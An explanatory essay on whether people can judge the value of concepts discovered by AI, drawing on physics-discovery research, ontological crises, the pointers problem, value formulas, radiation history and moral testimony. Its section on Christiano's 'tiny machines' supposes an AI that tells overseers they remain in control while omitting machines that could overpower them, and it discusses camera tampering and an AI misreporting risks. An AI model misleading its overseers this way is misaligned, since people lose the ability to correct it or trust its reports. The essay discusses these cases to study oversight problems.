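# Can people judge the moral significance of concepts discovered by AI?

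## What is an AI-discovered concept, and why would people have to judge it?

A concept is a way of grouping or measuring things that helps its holder predict, explain or act. For example, the concept "ripe" helps a shopper pick out pears to eat tonight. "Blood pressure" is another concept, and someone had to come up with it before doctors could measure it. Until recently every scientific concept came from people, but machine-learning systems now form concepts too. A system that learns to predict something develops internal quantities that make the prediction easier, and people may not have a word for them. An AI-discovered concept is a quantity or grouping of this kind that is useful for prediction and that no person held before.

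An AI that plans in terms of a new quantity will increase or decrease it, and somebody has to decide whether that is good, bad or neutral. Any values AI systems have come from human judgments, and no human has judged a quantity that nobody had noticed before.

### Some terms

An ontology is the set of things and properties that a person or an AI uses to describe the world. *Concept Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024) cites the classic finding that young children think a tall thin glass holds more than a short wide one, even after watching someone pour the same amount into each. These children lack the adult concept of volume. A parent and a small child sharing juice may therefore both want a fair split but disagree about which split is fair, and this will look like a disagreement about values.

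Value feedback is any human judgment that something is better, worse, permitted or forbidden, when developers use it to train or guide an AI. A thumbs-down on a chatbot's answer is one example. *The Specification Trap* (Spizzirri, 2026) describes the main forms: people rank pairs of outputs, write down principles, or act while a system infers their goals from their behavior. These judgments can concern different kinds of value. A bus ticket has instrumental value, which means it is valuable because of what it brings about. An afternoon with a friend has final value, which means it is valuable for its own sake. Moral status is different from both. It is the standing of a being whose interests count for its own sake. A dog has this standing and a sofa doesn't, so kicking a dog wrongs the dog itself, while kicking a sofa wrongs at most its owner.

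Interpretability is the study of what a trained model represents internally and how it uses those representations. These are often messy. In *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* (2026), researchers looked inside models trained on video for a familiar concept, the direction in which an object moves. They found it spread over tens of roughly independent components, and they had to adjust dozens of dimensions at once to steer it.

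Understanding, finally, comes in degrees, as Baumberger (2019) argues in *Explicating objectual understanding*. Four grades will do for the present purpose, and poison ivy illustrates them all:

- **Referring to it.** A child can point at "that plant by the fence".
- **Knowing its effects.** The child learns that touching it brings on a rash.
- **Sorting new cases.** A hiker recognises the plant on a trail she has never walked.
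- **Explaining it.** A dermatologist knows that an oil on the leaves sets off an immune reaction in the skin.

The fourth grade may depend on the third. Strevens (2024), in *Grasp and Scientific Understanding*, argues that understanding requires grasping a correct explanation as well as having one, and that a person grasps a property to the extent that she can recognise instances of it. If Strevens is right, a student who can recite an explanation but can't recognise the things it mentions doesn't understand it. An AI could put many people in the same position by giving them correct explanations that mention properties they can't recognise.

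A value judgment may not require every grade on the list. The parent who keeps toddlers away from the fence needs only the first two, and the warden who has to clear the plant from a park needs the third. It is much less obvious that anyone ever needs the fourth to judge well.

### Variables that nobody could name

In July 2022 a group at Columbia University reported in *Nature Computational Science* that its program had picked out physical variables the group could not identify. The paper, *Automated discovery of fundamental variables hidden in experimental data*, followed an earlier version by Chen, Huang and colleagues (2021), *Discovering State Variables Hidden in Experimental Data*. State variables are a set of numbers that describe a system completely and without redundancy. For a swinging pendulum, the usual two are the angle of the arm and the speed at which the angle changes, but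 the arm's kinetic and potential energy could also serve. Physicists normally choose the variables before they look for laws. Chen and colleagues wanted a program to choose the variables from video alone.

They worked in two stages. A single frame of their video contains 49,152 numbers (128 by 128 pixels in three colours), but it cannot show speed, so they gave a neural network pairs of consecutive frames. The network compressed each pair into a shorter code and predicted the next pair from it. This code was still far longer than necessary. To find out how many independent variables it held, the researchers treated each code as a point in space and counted the neighbours within a given radius. Doubling the radius doubles the count if the points lie along a line and quadruples it if they lie on a surface. In general, the count grows as *r* to the power *d*, where *r* is the radius and *d*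 is the number of independent variables, so they could work out *d* from the rate of growth. In the second stage, another network compressed the code to exactly *d* numbers, the candidate state variables, from which it could rebuild the full code.

The textbook description of a double pendulum, one arm hanging from another, uses four variables: two angles and two angular velocities. The program estimated 4.7, according to Columbia Engineering (2022), and the team worked with four. Two of the resulting variables loosely matched the angles of the arms. The team tried to match the other two with velocities, energies and combinations of known quantities, but found no match. When they restarted the program, it produced the same number of variables, but different ones. They then ran it on systems that had no known list of variables for comparison, and it produced 8 for an inflatable "air dancer"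 outside a car lot, 8 for a lava lamp and 24 for a film of a fire.

The double pendulum's four variables described a system that people can already describe well, and they kept much of the familiar information. After training on a labelled sample, a small additional network could recover the two angles from the four numbers with an error of about ten degrees, though it did much worse on the velocities. So the pendulum case shows only an unfamiliar set of coordinates for familiar facts. The fire case is more interesting because nobody can say what the familiar facts would be.

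Zhang, Goldfeder and Lipson (2024), in *Aligning AI-driven Discovery with Human Intuition*, searched for a formula that would express the 2022 method's variables in terms of angles and angular velocities, and found none. They also re-ran that method and got roughly 4, 5 and 10 variables for the air dancer, the lava lamp and the fire, so the counts Columbia announced deserve little weight. Their own method penalises variables that jump from one frame to the next. It yields smoother variables with explicit formulas, but these still do not match the ones people use.

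Other groups have taken similar approaches. Moore, Mann and Chen (2024), in *Automated Global Analysis of Experimental Dynamics through Low-Dimensional Linear Embeddings*, found that three new coordinates were enough to describe Hodgkin and Huxley's 1952 model of nerve impulses, which has four variables. The system in *AI-Newton* (2025) defines its own concepts from raw data and uses them to arrive at Newton's second law and the conservation of energy.

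Most of these successors tend towards the concepts of human physics because their builders wanted variables that scientists could read. A developer who only wants good predictions has no reason to require this. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) lists the construction of new theoretical frameworks among the things AI still needs for breakthroughs like Einstein's. But AI systems have settled several famous open problems in mathematics over the past year, so this gap is a poor reason to postpone the question.

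### What happens to a goal when the ontology changes

Theorists had reached the problem from another direction some years earlier. Suppose a programmer defines an agent's goal in terms of the agent's ontology, and the agent then learns a better ontology. The goal may no longer refer to anything. De Blanc (2011) called this an ontological crisis in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*.

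De Blanc's worked example is an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four cells. It can step left or right, and can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then finds out that the corridor has five cells. The old goal is a function *U* that assigns a number to each of the four old cells, so it is undefined for the five new ones. De Blanc looks for a translation φ that turns each new cell into a probability distribution over old cells, so that the agent can apply *U* to the translation. He chooses φ and a reverse translation so that, starting from either model, translating a state into the other model, predicting a step there and translating back matches the original model's prediction as closely as possible. In his best run, the ends of the new corridor map to the ends of the old one, and the extra middle cell splits about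 evenly between the two old middle cells. The agent still heads for the right end.

It works because the two corridors have almost the same shape. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it is impractical for large ontologies. The method also returns the best available translation even when that translation is bad, so an agent that met something with no counterpart in its old ontology would still get a number, and that number might be meaningless.

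People's values seem to survive such changes. People kept caring about their children after physics replaced solid atoms with quantum fields. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, explain that everything people value belongs to high-level descriptions of the world, which can stay the same while the low-level ones change. In a footnote, they add that they would like to be able to say what happens when the high level changes radically. An AI-discovered concept could just as well be about the things human values concern, such as minds, illnesses or societies, as about particles.

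### The pointers problem

De Blanc's agent has to carry its own goal from one model to another. With people and AI, there are two minds, and the goal is in one of them. John Wentworth's essay *The Pointers Problem* starts from the observation that people mostly value things like trees and other people's happiness, rather than their own sensations or the positions of atoms. People infer these things from what they see, so in that sense the things are variables in people's own model of the world. Yet a person who cares about a stranger wants her to actually be happy, and would not be satisfied by a convincing picture of her smiling.

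An AI that is supposed to serve those values inherits the person's mistakes if it relies on the person's model, but its own model may lack the variables that the person's values take as inputs. Wentworth's example is someone who values the happiness of ghosts. Ghosts don't exist, so it is unclear what the AI should do to serve that value. Trees are easier, since a very different mind studying the Earth would probably notice that it can learn about other trees by studying one.

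In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) work out when one agent can be sure that its concept can be recovered from another agent's concepts. For example, if a gas at equilibrium is divided into well-separated chunks, its temperature accounts for everything the chunks have in common and can be worked out from any single chunk. They prove that a concept with both properties is a function of the variables in any other model that makes the same predictions and also accounts for what the chunks share, and that no weaker condition guarantees this. But the proof assumes that the two agents already make the same predictions about the system, and an AI's new concept is most valuable where the AI can predict things that people cannot.

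An AI-discovered concept is a variable in the AI's model of the world that matches nothing in the human model. The ghost is the reverse, a variable in the human model that matches nothing in the AI's. *The Pointers Problem* also touches on AI-discovered concepts: an AI might ask people to rank its possible actions, but the actions may not fit into their model of the world, just as genetic engineering might not have fit into a premodern thinker's.

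### The gap in the data

Suppose someone runs a descendant of the Columbia program on hospital records, and it finds a quantity that predicts how patients fare. No doctor has ever named this quantity, and a new treatment would raise it. Developers have used many human judgments to train the AI that recommends treatments, but none of those judgments is about this quantity. It will have varied among the patients in question, but nobody was looking at it, so the judgments bear on it only through whatever happened to vary with it. The AI will still extrapolate from them to a verdict on the treatment.

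Worse, the gap may be mistaken for a preference. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) argues that what a person values, "and is even capable of valuing", depends on the concepts she is using. In its example, Alice would love a pastry from a bakery in an enclosed courtyard. She could reach it through a neighbouring building, but doesn't realise the building is unlocked, so she settles for fast food. A system that assumes she knows the way concludes that she prefers fast food. In the paper's simulations, a standard learning algorithm made this mistake with confidence. An algorithm that estimated both Alice's understanding of the streets and her tastes inferred her preference correctly, and 100 people who watched the same routes reasoned more like this second algorithm.

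Alice, though, already preferred the bakery, and the second algorithm could use the preference she showed on another map, where the way was open. Nobody has an existing preference about the hospital quantity in any setting. A careful system could infer that people don't mention the quantity because they are unaware of it, not because they are indifferent to it, but it still could not predict what they would say if they knew about it.

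Asking them again may not help either. Spizzirri argues that new preference data does not solve this sort of problem, because people still express their preferences using their old concepts. One reply is that people can learn new concepts, as children do when they learn the concept of volume and can then discuss amounts of juice with anyone.

On one view, that reply settles the matter. The conceptual distance to a concept is the amount a person would have to learn to reach a given grade of understanding of it. On this view, a greater distance only means more to learn, and with enough explanation a person can always reach a judgment worth having. (The explanation has to be honest. Getting an AI to report truthfully what it knows when people cannot check the answer is a separate problem, which researchers call eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK.) The opposing view is that beyond some distance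 no amount of explanation gives people a judgment of their own. Demski and Garrabrant compare a capable AI helping a human to an adult helping a toddler, who can seem to want almost anything if the adult sets up the questions in the right way. The dispute is about whether people's answers, once an AI has explained its concept, would depend on the concept itself or, like the toddler's, on how the question was put.

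## Can people judge an unfamiliar thing by its effects alone?

Most people who want asbestos removed from a school roof could not say what kind of mineral it is. They know that breathing in the fibres can kill, which is enough to judge that it should go. If AI-discovered concepts work the same way, a person needs only the second grade of understanding, knowing a thing's effects, to judge them. She can then base her judgment on things she already has views about, such as illness, pain and freedom.

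### Values that follow from other values

De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, argues that human values have a generative structure. A person cares about a few basic things, and her beliefs about what leads to what turn these into views about countless others. De Font-Reaulx has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin, but he is confident that the cousin doesn't want a scorpion in the bedroom tonight. He can infer this from what scorpions do and the cousin's presumable wish to stay healthy, without seeing the cousin run from one. People can likewise predict that others would want to avoid an unprecedented catastrophe, although nobody has had the chance to show an attitude towards one.

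A system that learns tastes from correlations, as Spotify does with music, needs precedents, and a new concept has none. But de Font-Reaulx defines a person's value for something as the judgment they would make if they encountered it, so people can value things they have never thought about. On that definition, people may already have a value for the hospital quantity that no doctor has named, and anyone who knows their other values and the quantity's effects could work out what that value is.

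His formula for doing so is:

*V*(*o*) = *r*(*o*) + Σ Impact(*o*, *x*)

Here *o* is the outcome in question, such as a patient having more of the hospital quantity, and *V*(*o*) is its total value to a person. The term *r*(*o*) is its final value to her. Each *x* is some other outcome that *o* makes more or less likely, and Σ means that she adds up the impacts for every such *x*. De Font-Reaulx defines the impact as the expected value with *o* minus the expected value without it:

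Impact(*o*, *x*) = [*V*(*x*)*P*(*x*|*o*) + *V*(¬*x*)*P*(¬*x*|*o*)] − [*V*(*x*)*P*(*x*|¬*o*) + *V*(¬*x*)*P*(¬*x*|¬*o*)]

The sign ¬ means "not", and *P*(*x*|*o*) is the probability that the person gives to *x* if *o* happens. She has to imagine bringing *o* about, rather than learning that it has happened. Seeing open umbrellas is evidence of rain, but handing out umbrellas doesn't cause rain. The subtraction measures how much difference *o* makes. A flu vaccine is worth a lot to someone who catches flu easily and nothing to someone who is already immune, because it doesn't change her chance of catching flu.

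Since the two probabilities in each bracket add up to 1, the definition simplifies to:

Impact(*o*, *x*) = [*V*(*x*) − *V*(¬*x*)] × [*P*(*x*|*o*) − *P*(*x*|¬*o*)]

The first factor is how much better or worse *x* is than its absence, which people can judge because *x* is familiar. The second is how much *o* changes the probability of *x*, which is a factual question that doctors, statisticians or an AI can answer.

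Suppose an unnamed property raises a patient's risk of some illness from 1% to 3%. She values having the illness at −100 and not having it at 0. The impact is −100 × (0.03 − 0.01) = −2. If the property has no other effects and no final value, its total value is −2, and she should want less of it. She doesn't need to know what it is. (She does need to count each effect once. The −100 already includes the wages she would lose while ill, so lost wages can't go on the list again.)

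The total also depends on *r*(*o*), the value the property has for its own sake. If *r*(*o*) is +5, the total is +3 and she should want more of the property. If it is −50, the total is −52, which is much worse than the −2 from the effects alone. The effects are the same in all three cases, but they don't determine whether the total is positive or negative. Larger effects could. If the property raised the risk from 1% to 61%, its impact would be −60, and only an *r*(*o*) above +60 could outweigh that.

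Everyone sets *r*(*o*) to zero for asbestos without noticing, since nobody thinks that mineral fibres are good or bad for their own sake. Setting it to zero for a property that nobody understands is an assumption, because the property might itself be a kind of pleasure or suffering, perhaps in a being with moral status.

### The tiny machines

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano reached a similar view while worrying about whether people would stay in control. Suppose an AI plans to build machines so tiny and strange that nothing in people's picture of the world corresponds to them. People ask whether they are still in control. Before answering, the AI translates its picture of the world into theirs. The translation leaves out the machines, so the AI says yes. But the machines could easily overpower everyone, and computers built from them are steering the future.

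Christiano at first expected this to be a severe problem. He now tentatively thinks it probably isn't one, unless something else goes wrong first. His reason is that events people can't understand do harm only through consequences they can understand. Tiny machines, for example, are a threat only if they touch things people recognise, and people can describe and object to the changes that result.

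In his scenario, people most need to stay safe and think clearly, and they can describe both in familiar terms. If they keep both, their future selves can learn about the machines and decide what to do. Suppose the machines bias seemingly random events in people's brains so that people choose to make more paperclips. People can object as soon as they learn that these events push them towards making paperclips, even if they don't know how the machines do it.

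But the AI might know about the machines without having worked out what they will do decades from now. Christiano replies that an AI that uses them to cause trouble, or could prevent the trouble, must be reasoning about the long term in some form. People can then ask for the conclusions of that reasoning and ignore the machinery. Even if computers made of tiny machines do the reasoning, the AI must either understand roughly why they will produce a certain result or simulate them step by step. Either way, it gains knowledge that it could express in human terms.

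Christiano's argument leaves *r*(*o*) out. This is reasonable for his question, which is whether people keep the ability to learn more and change course. If they do, they can correct a mistake about final value later. The omission matters more when a decision is hard to reverse, or when the thing itself is bad for as long as it lasts. His argument also assumes that people have AI help as capable as the AI causing the problem. Without that help, people might fail to describe the consequences in time, even if a full description were possible.

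### How people judged radiation

People had to judge ionising radiation before they understood it, and the record of its effects now covers 130 years. Wilhelm Röntgen discovered X-rays in November 1895. *Hazards of ionising radiation* (Doll, 1995) reports that within about three months, one experimenter had given himself a bald patch by trying to detect a coin through his head. Another man exposed his abdomen for two hours a day and developed pain and diarrhoea. He recovered during a fortnight in the country, fell ill again when he went back to work, and got better once he shielded his body with lead. This amounted to a small experiment on himself, and it required no knowledge of physics beyond the fact that something was coming out of the tube.

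It took longer to find out which of the tube's emissions caused the harm. Sylvanus Thompson, the first president of Britain's Röntgen Society, suspected electric charges. Others blamed ozone, ultraviolet light or particles of platinum. Some doctors who mistakenly blamed electricity relied on a grounded aluminium sheet for protection. In 1900, Robert Kienböck's experiments on rats convinced most researchers that the rays themselves were responsible, but a leading American textbook still recommended the sheet in 1903.

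By then the work was already much less deadly. *Early X-ray workers* (Kemerink, van Engelshoven and colleagues, 2015) estimates that a person who took up X-ray work in 1896 had a 10–25% risk of eventually dying from radiation, compared with 1–2% for someone who started in the early 1900s. Nobody at the time could have explained how the rays damage DNA.

The slower harms of X-rays are weaker evidence that people can judge an unfamiliar thing by its effects alone. Skin cancers began to appear on X-ray workers' hands about four years after the discovery of X-rays, but doctors argued for decades about whether X-rays caused leukaemia. In 1934 two reviewers still couldn't decide whether to list it among the injuries. The first strong evidence came in 1944, when a researcher named March compared death notices and found that leukaemia accounted for 4.57% of deaths among American radiologists and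 0.44% among other physicians.

Safety limits, meanwhile, were based on the harms that people could see. Doctors used reddened skin as a crude gauge of dose, according to *Historical view of the effects of radiation on cancer cells*. In 1925 the physicist Arthur Mutscheller proposed that workers should receive each month no more than a hundredth of the dose that reddens skin. Lambert, in *Radiation*, a history written for the European Environment Agency, puts this at very roughly 700 millisieverts a year, 35 times the limit for workers when he was writing. Lambert sees no sign that the people who set limits in those years realised that cancer, the most important effect, could appear after a long delay.

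They also had trouble recognising the same hazard in new places. Miners in Schneeberg and Joachimsthal had long been dying of a chest disease that people called mountain sickness. Two doctors showed in 1879 that it was cancer, and it was later found to account for 42% of the miners' deaths between 1875 and 1912. Yet according to Doll, radon, a radioactive gas, was first suggested as a possible cause in 1921. Around the same time, young women in New Jersey were painting watch dials with radium and shaping the brushes with their lips. Lambert reports that a dentist who saw their diseased jaws in 1924 blamed phosphorus, before a local pathologist identified the radium. People could know what an X-ray tube does to a hand without knowing to worry about the air in a mine or a pot of paint. They needed the third grade of understanding, the ability to sort new cases, to recognise those hazards.

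The fourth grade, explaining how radiation acts, helps most with doses nobody has been able to study. Doll notes that researchers don't know how radiation before birth causes intellectual disability, and so can't say what the same dose would do if it arrived slowly. But theory has also misled people, and counting effects corrected it. In 1956 Britain's Medical Research Council relied on animals and plants to estimate that 0.3 to 0.8 gray, a measure of absorbed dose, would double the human mutation rate. Forty years of observations on the children of survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki showed no statistically significant effect on any of eight indicators. The observations suggest a doubling dose of about 4 gray for slow exposure, five times the upper end of the old estimate.

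The argument over low doses continues. In July 2026 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission proposed to stop requiring operators to keep radiation doses "as low as reasonably achievable". But Mondaq's *NRC Proposes Overhaul Of Radiation Protection Framework* (2026) reports that the commission kept its linear model, in which any dose adds some risk, because it found too little evidence for a safe threshold. In Texas Public Radio's *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule* (2026), David Brenner of Columbia University explains that the evidence is hard to get because researchers are looking for a very small increase in cancer, which about 40% of Americans develop at some point anyway.

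Everyone in this dispute agrees that cancer is bad. They disagree about how likely low doses are to cause it, and about how much money and trouble it is reasonable to spend on reducing that risk. A better understanding of what low doses do to cells would help people estimate the risk, but physics cannot settle how much it is reasonable to spend.

So people needed very little physics to make the value judgment, and most of the delay was in finding the effects. Radiation is a favourable case, though. Its *r*(*o*) is zero, and people already had words for all its harms, such as burns, cancers and deaths.

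### When the list of effects has gaps

A list of effects can be incomplete even if it includes the late ones. *Unintended Consequences* (Halpern, Piermont and Vierø, 2026) models a story about a governor in colonial India who offers a bounty for dead cobras. In the model, he expects a result worth −1 with the bounty and −2 without it. Local people then breed cobras to collect the money, some of the snakes escape, and the actual result is −5. The governor knew the value of everything on his list, but he had left out the possibility that people would breed snakes.

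Halpern and colleagues describe an imaginary tribe that performs a ritual before dawn every day because its members believe the sun would not rise otherwise. The sun rises every day, as they expect, and because they never skip the ritual, they never learn that it does nothing. Similarly, a hospital that gave a new treatment to every patient could fail to learn that the treatment did nothing. Watching effects teaches people little about what caused them unless they also see what happens without the supposed cause.

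In *Beyond Uncertainty*, Steele and Stefánsson consider a deeper gap, where people lack the concepts to list an effect at all. When Iceland built its first hydropower plant in 1904, some people thought imported coal was a viable alternative. Hydropower does less damage to the climate, which was one of the best reasons to prefer it, but this played no part in the decision. Scientists had already described how human activity could warm the planet, but the idea was not widely known until the 1970s. There may be other effects that nobody has described, just as nobody before the late nineteenth century could have listed an effect on electrons.

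This also weakens Christiano's point about long-term reasoning. An AI must reason about a distant result to aim at it, but it can cause one by accident without that reasoning. The builders of early factories changed the climate without thinking about it, and an AI could similarly cause unintended effects with a property that it understands better than people do but still not fully.

One reply is to add an entry for unknown outcomes to the list. Steele and Stefánsson do this for solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by using particles high in the atmosphere to reflect some sunlight back into space. Alongside the outcomes a policymaker can describe, they include a catch-all for those she can't. She may think geoengineering is better in every case she can describe and still reject it because of how bad she expects the catch-all to be.

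Halpern and colleagues write a similar idea as a formula. In simplified form, the value of an action is:

ξ*v*\* + (1 − ξ) × (expected value of the known outcomes)

The symbol ξ stands for the probability of a surprise that the person's current beliefs can't explain, and *v*\* for her best guess at what such a surprise would be worth. Suppose the known effects of raising the hospital quantity add up to +10, and she values such a surprise at −300. The expected value is +6.9 if she thinks a surprise has a 1% chance, and −5.5 if she thinks it has a 5% chance.

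So she can reason about effects that she can't name, but her verdict now depends on whether she picked 1% or 5%. She can take some guidance from history, since new technologies have often surprised people and familiar ones do so less, but that guidance is about new things in general. She would give the same numbers for any other property that seemed equally new, so the catch-all can justify caution, but she can't learn anything about this property from it.

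She may also have to revise the rest of the list when she learns of an effect she hadn't considered. In *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, Steele and Stefánsson argue that learning a new concept can rationally change the relative probabilities of the old possibilities, contrary to what economists have proposed. A doctor in 1930 who learned that radiation can cause mutations would have had a new effect to consider and a reason to take the disputed reports of leukaemia more seriously.

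### Where the probabilities come from

De Font-Reaulx uses the person's own probabilities in his formula, but points out that they may be wrong. For example, someone may value smoking only because they falsely believe it is harmless, and it is unclear whether an AI should then help them smoke. People start with no probabilities of their own for an AI-discovered property, and the obvious source is the AI that found it.

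This depends heavily on the AI's honesty and accuracy. If it reports that the risk of illness stays at 1% when the risk rises to 3%, the patient calculates an impact of 0 and has no objection. Her judgment is then worthless even though her values are sound. The problem is worse for rare disasters. If she values an outcome at −1,000,000, an error of one in 100,000 in its probability shifts the total by 10, far more than the illness does in the example. Christiano's reply that the AI must know the long-term consequences doesn't help much, because people still have to get it to report them truthfully, which is the problem of eliciting latent knowledge.

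People also cannot always check the report by looking for themselves. Christiano regards misleading observations as a serious and separate problem. The tiny machines might tamper with a camera so that it shows a calm scene whatever is happening. An AI that had learned to report what people would conclude from the video would then also report that all is well. Christiano is optimistic about consequences that people would understand if told about them, but he does not guarantee that people will be told.

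A randomized trial is the best reply to several of these objections. Researchers split patients into two groups at random, give one group the treatment, and count what happens in both. They measure the probabilities themselves, so they don't need the AI's, and they don't need to know how the treatment works. Millions of people have taken the diabetes drug metformin over more than 70 years, as Asimov Press' *The Legibility Problem* notes, and scientists still don't fully understand its mechanism. If researchers count deaths from any cause and ask patients how they feel, they can also detect some effects that nobody thought to list.

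But trials work well only for effects that are fairly common and appear fairly quickly. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 1% to 3% by the usual statistical standard, researchers need about 770 people in each group. To detect a rise from 40% to 40.1%, the kind of increase Brenner describes for cancer, they need nearly four million in each. A four-year trial of X-ray work starting in 1896 would have found the burns and missed most of the cancers. Researchers also can't run a randomized trial of planet-wide solar geoengineering, because there is only one Earth.

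If an AI recommends a drug because it raises the hospital quantity, a trial can show that the drug is safe even if nobody can recognise the quantity. But that result applies only to the drug. When the AI proposes a diet or a change to the ward lighting that raises the same quantity, people have to run a new trial or trust the AI's claim that the cases are alike. The miners had the same problem. People had tested metformin over a long period, from herbal medicine through animal studies to clinical trials, and the Asimov Press essay warns that discoveries by AI may not come with such a history. Testing every proposal separately will not work if discoveries arrive faster than people can run the tests.

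### Effects that need new concepts

So far the effects have mostly been familiar. Suppose instead that, according to the AI, the hospital quantity mainly lowers a second quantity that nobody has named either. The patient can't fill in *V*(*x*) for that effect.

She can ask what the second quantity leads to. This is legitimate because *V*(*x*), like *V*(*o*), consists of a final value plus the impacts on further outcomes. Someone who has never heard of bacteria can't evaluate their presence in Alice's lungs, but can evaluate the weeks of coughing that follow. The AI can keep tracing effects until it reaches something people know, which will probably happen soon for anything like an illness. If Christiano is right, it will eventually happen for everything that could threaten people.

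An AI might also correctly report that a property changes nothing people would ever notice in their bodies, minds or surroundings. That report gives no evidence about whether the property, or any unfamiliar thing it brings about, has value for its own sake. A person who relies on effects alone would call the property indifferent, and she would be assuming that neither has such value.

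## When must people grasp the concept itself?

To judge whether something is good for its own sake, a person has to consider it apart from its effects. In *Principia Ethica* (1903), G. E. Moore proposed imagining the thing existing entirely on its own and asking whether it would be good that it existed. Most people can try this with an hour of happiness or a heap of gravel. A patient who knows the unnamed hospital quantity only as "whatever it is that gets people home sooner" can't try it, because she knows only an effect of the quantity and has nothing to imagine once she sets that effect aside.

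If hedonists are right that only pleasure and suffering have final value, the patient can fill in the final-value term of de Font-Reaulx's formula without grasping the concept itself. She only needs to learn whether the quantity is an experience, and how pleasant or unpleasant it is. But many people also value friendship, knowledge or wilderness for their own sake, and they would need to know enough about the quantity to tell whether it is like any of these. Even a hedonist could not fill in the term if the quantity were an experience that nobody had ever had.

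### Unfamiliar experiences

The philosopher L. A. Paul thinks people often can't work out in advance what a new experience would be worth to them. In *Précis of “Transformative Experience”*, Paul (2019) imagines Dracula offering a woman the chance to become a vampire and wanting an immediate answer. All the vampires the woman has met recommend it. A friend who has become one is sure she will be happy, but says she would have to become a vampire herself to understand the value of being one.

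Paul calls an experience transformative if it teaches a person something she could learn only by having it and also changes what she most deeply cares about. Having a first child often does both. Tasting durian for the first time, an example in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, teaches a person how it tastes but rarely changes her life.

If what matters to someone deciding whether to have a child is what being a parent would be like, Paul argues, she can't put a value on that outcome beforehand. No description will tell her, just as no description conveys light blue to someone who has never seen colour. Experts and friends can say what it was like for them, but not what it will be like for her. Nor can she simply consult her present preferences, because the experience may replace them. (The argument concerns only people who choose on the basis of what their lives would be like.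 A king who just wants an heir can decide without it.)

The main reply to Paul is that a person can have good evidence about how much she would like something without knowing what it is like. Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa (2015) defend this view in *Expecting the Unexpected*. Kidney stones are a convincing example, because hardly anyone who has never had one doubts that it would be awful. Paul could still say that these people don't know exactly how awful it would be, but they can decide to drink more water to avoid kidney stones without knowing that.

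The reply works less well when an experience changes the people who report on it. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Transformative Experiences* (2025) points out that war makes some people kinder and others more callous. A man whom war has made callous may not mind being callous. If he says he is content with how he turned out, his listeners learn that he approves by his new standards, but they still have to decide whether to use those standards. The vampires' enthusiasm raises the same doubt.

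Suppose raising the hospital quantity puts patients into a state of mind that nobody has been in before. The first volunteers would have no reports to go on. Their own reports would help later patients a great deal if the volunteers could say "it hurts" or "it's like being slightly drunk", but much less if they said that other people wouldn't understand. Doctors and relatives might also have to choose for patients who can't choose for themselves. Some people already face this kind of choice when they decide whether someone else should gain a new sense through surgery, an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience*.

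### Taking someone's word for it

The patient would happily take the AI's word about her blood pressure. It is less clear whether she should take its word that the quantity is good, because many philosophers think there is something wrong with settling a moral question this way, even when the source is reliable. Their standard example is Eleanor, who enjoys meat but has begun to wonder whether eating it is wrong. She asks a trustworthy friend, who says it is, and Eleanor believes her without thinking about it further.

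Hills (2013), in *Moral Testimony*, suggests that Eleanor lacks moral understanding, which consists of a set of abilities. Let *p* be a moral claim, such as "it is wrong to raise this quantity in children", and let *q* be the reason why it is true. Someone who understands why *p* is true can follow another person's explanation of it and explain it in her own words. She can conclude *p* when told *q* and come up with *q* when told *p*, and she can do the same with a similar claim *p*′ and a similar reason *q*′. A friend can tell Eleanor *p* in a sentence, but Eleanor has to acquire the abilities through practice, much as people learn to ride a bicycle.

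Hills gives two reasons why the abilities matter. They let people judge other cases correctly, and do the right thing for the right reason. A shopkeeper who gives correct change only because somebody told him to is acting rightly, but he isn't responding to what makes it right. The first reason is the important one for value feedback. An AI will apply people's judgments to cases they never saw, and a person who can say only that *p* is true gives it very little guidance on those cases.

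Sarah McGrath draws a different puzzle from the oddity of moral deference. People readily defer to experts about deep and unobvious facts of physics or geography. In a 2011 paper, McGrath argues that if there were such facts about morality, deferring to whoever was best placed to discover them should seem just as normal, but it doesn't. In a 2014 project abstract for the American Council of Learned Societies, she nevertheless defends moral deference as a way of gaining moral knowledge.

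The best-known defence of moral testimony, Sliwa's *In defense of moral testimony* (2012), starts from ordinary cases of advice. Tom and Sara are planning a wedding and wonder whether it would be fair to ask his richer parents to pay more than hers. They stand to gain from one answer, so they ask a friend, and nobody finds this disturbing. Anna wants to be polite but can't always tell when an email is rude, so she relies on someone who is better at telling. Sliwa compares the ability to recognise rudeness to reading X-rays, where a doctor has to see many pictures before she can tell an artefact from a disease.

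Sliwa argues that Eleanor's case seems odd because people disagree about eating meat, so a different and equally reliable friend would have told her the opposite. The owner of a disputed Monet has the same problem if he simply believes one of the experts, so the problem isn't specific to moral questions. In other cases, asking seems odd because the person ought to know the answer already. A man who phones a friend to ask whether to ruin his suit to save a drowning child has something badly wrong with him, but he should certainly take the friend's advice.

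Sliwa seems to be right about the cases she describes, but the patient is less able to check the AI than Anna is to check her friend. Anna already has the concept of rudeness and can recognise obvious examples, so she has some way of telling that her friend is good at judging it. The patient knows of no obviously good or bad changes in the quantity that she could use to test the AI. Sliwa also points out that a sensible listener weighs what she hears against everything else she knows. Someone whose doctor recommended a spoonful of cyanide for a headache would refuse because she knows about cyanide, but the patient knows nothing comparable about the hospital quantity.

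According to *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer*, moral deference seems suspicious because it looks like deference to a peer, someone no better placed to judge than oneself. If this is the whole explanation, deferring to an AI whose moral judgment was clearly better than a person's would not be suspicious. But people would first need evidence that its judgment was better, and they couldn't get it from the AI's verdicts about things they don't understand.

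Deference also defeats the purpose of asking people. Developers collect value feedback to learn what the AI can't be trusted to decide alone. If a patient approves of raising the quantity because the AI told her it was good, her approval only repeats the AI's verdict. A thousand patients who approved for the same reason would add no evidence, though their approvals would look like independent judgments in the data. This is true even if Sliwa is right and each patient was sensible to defer.

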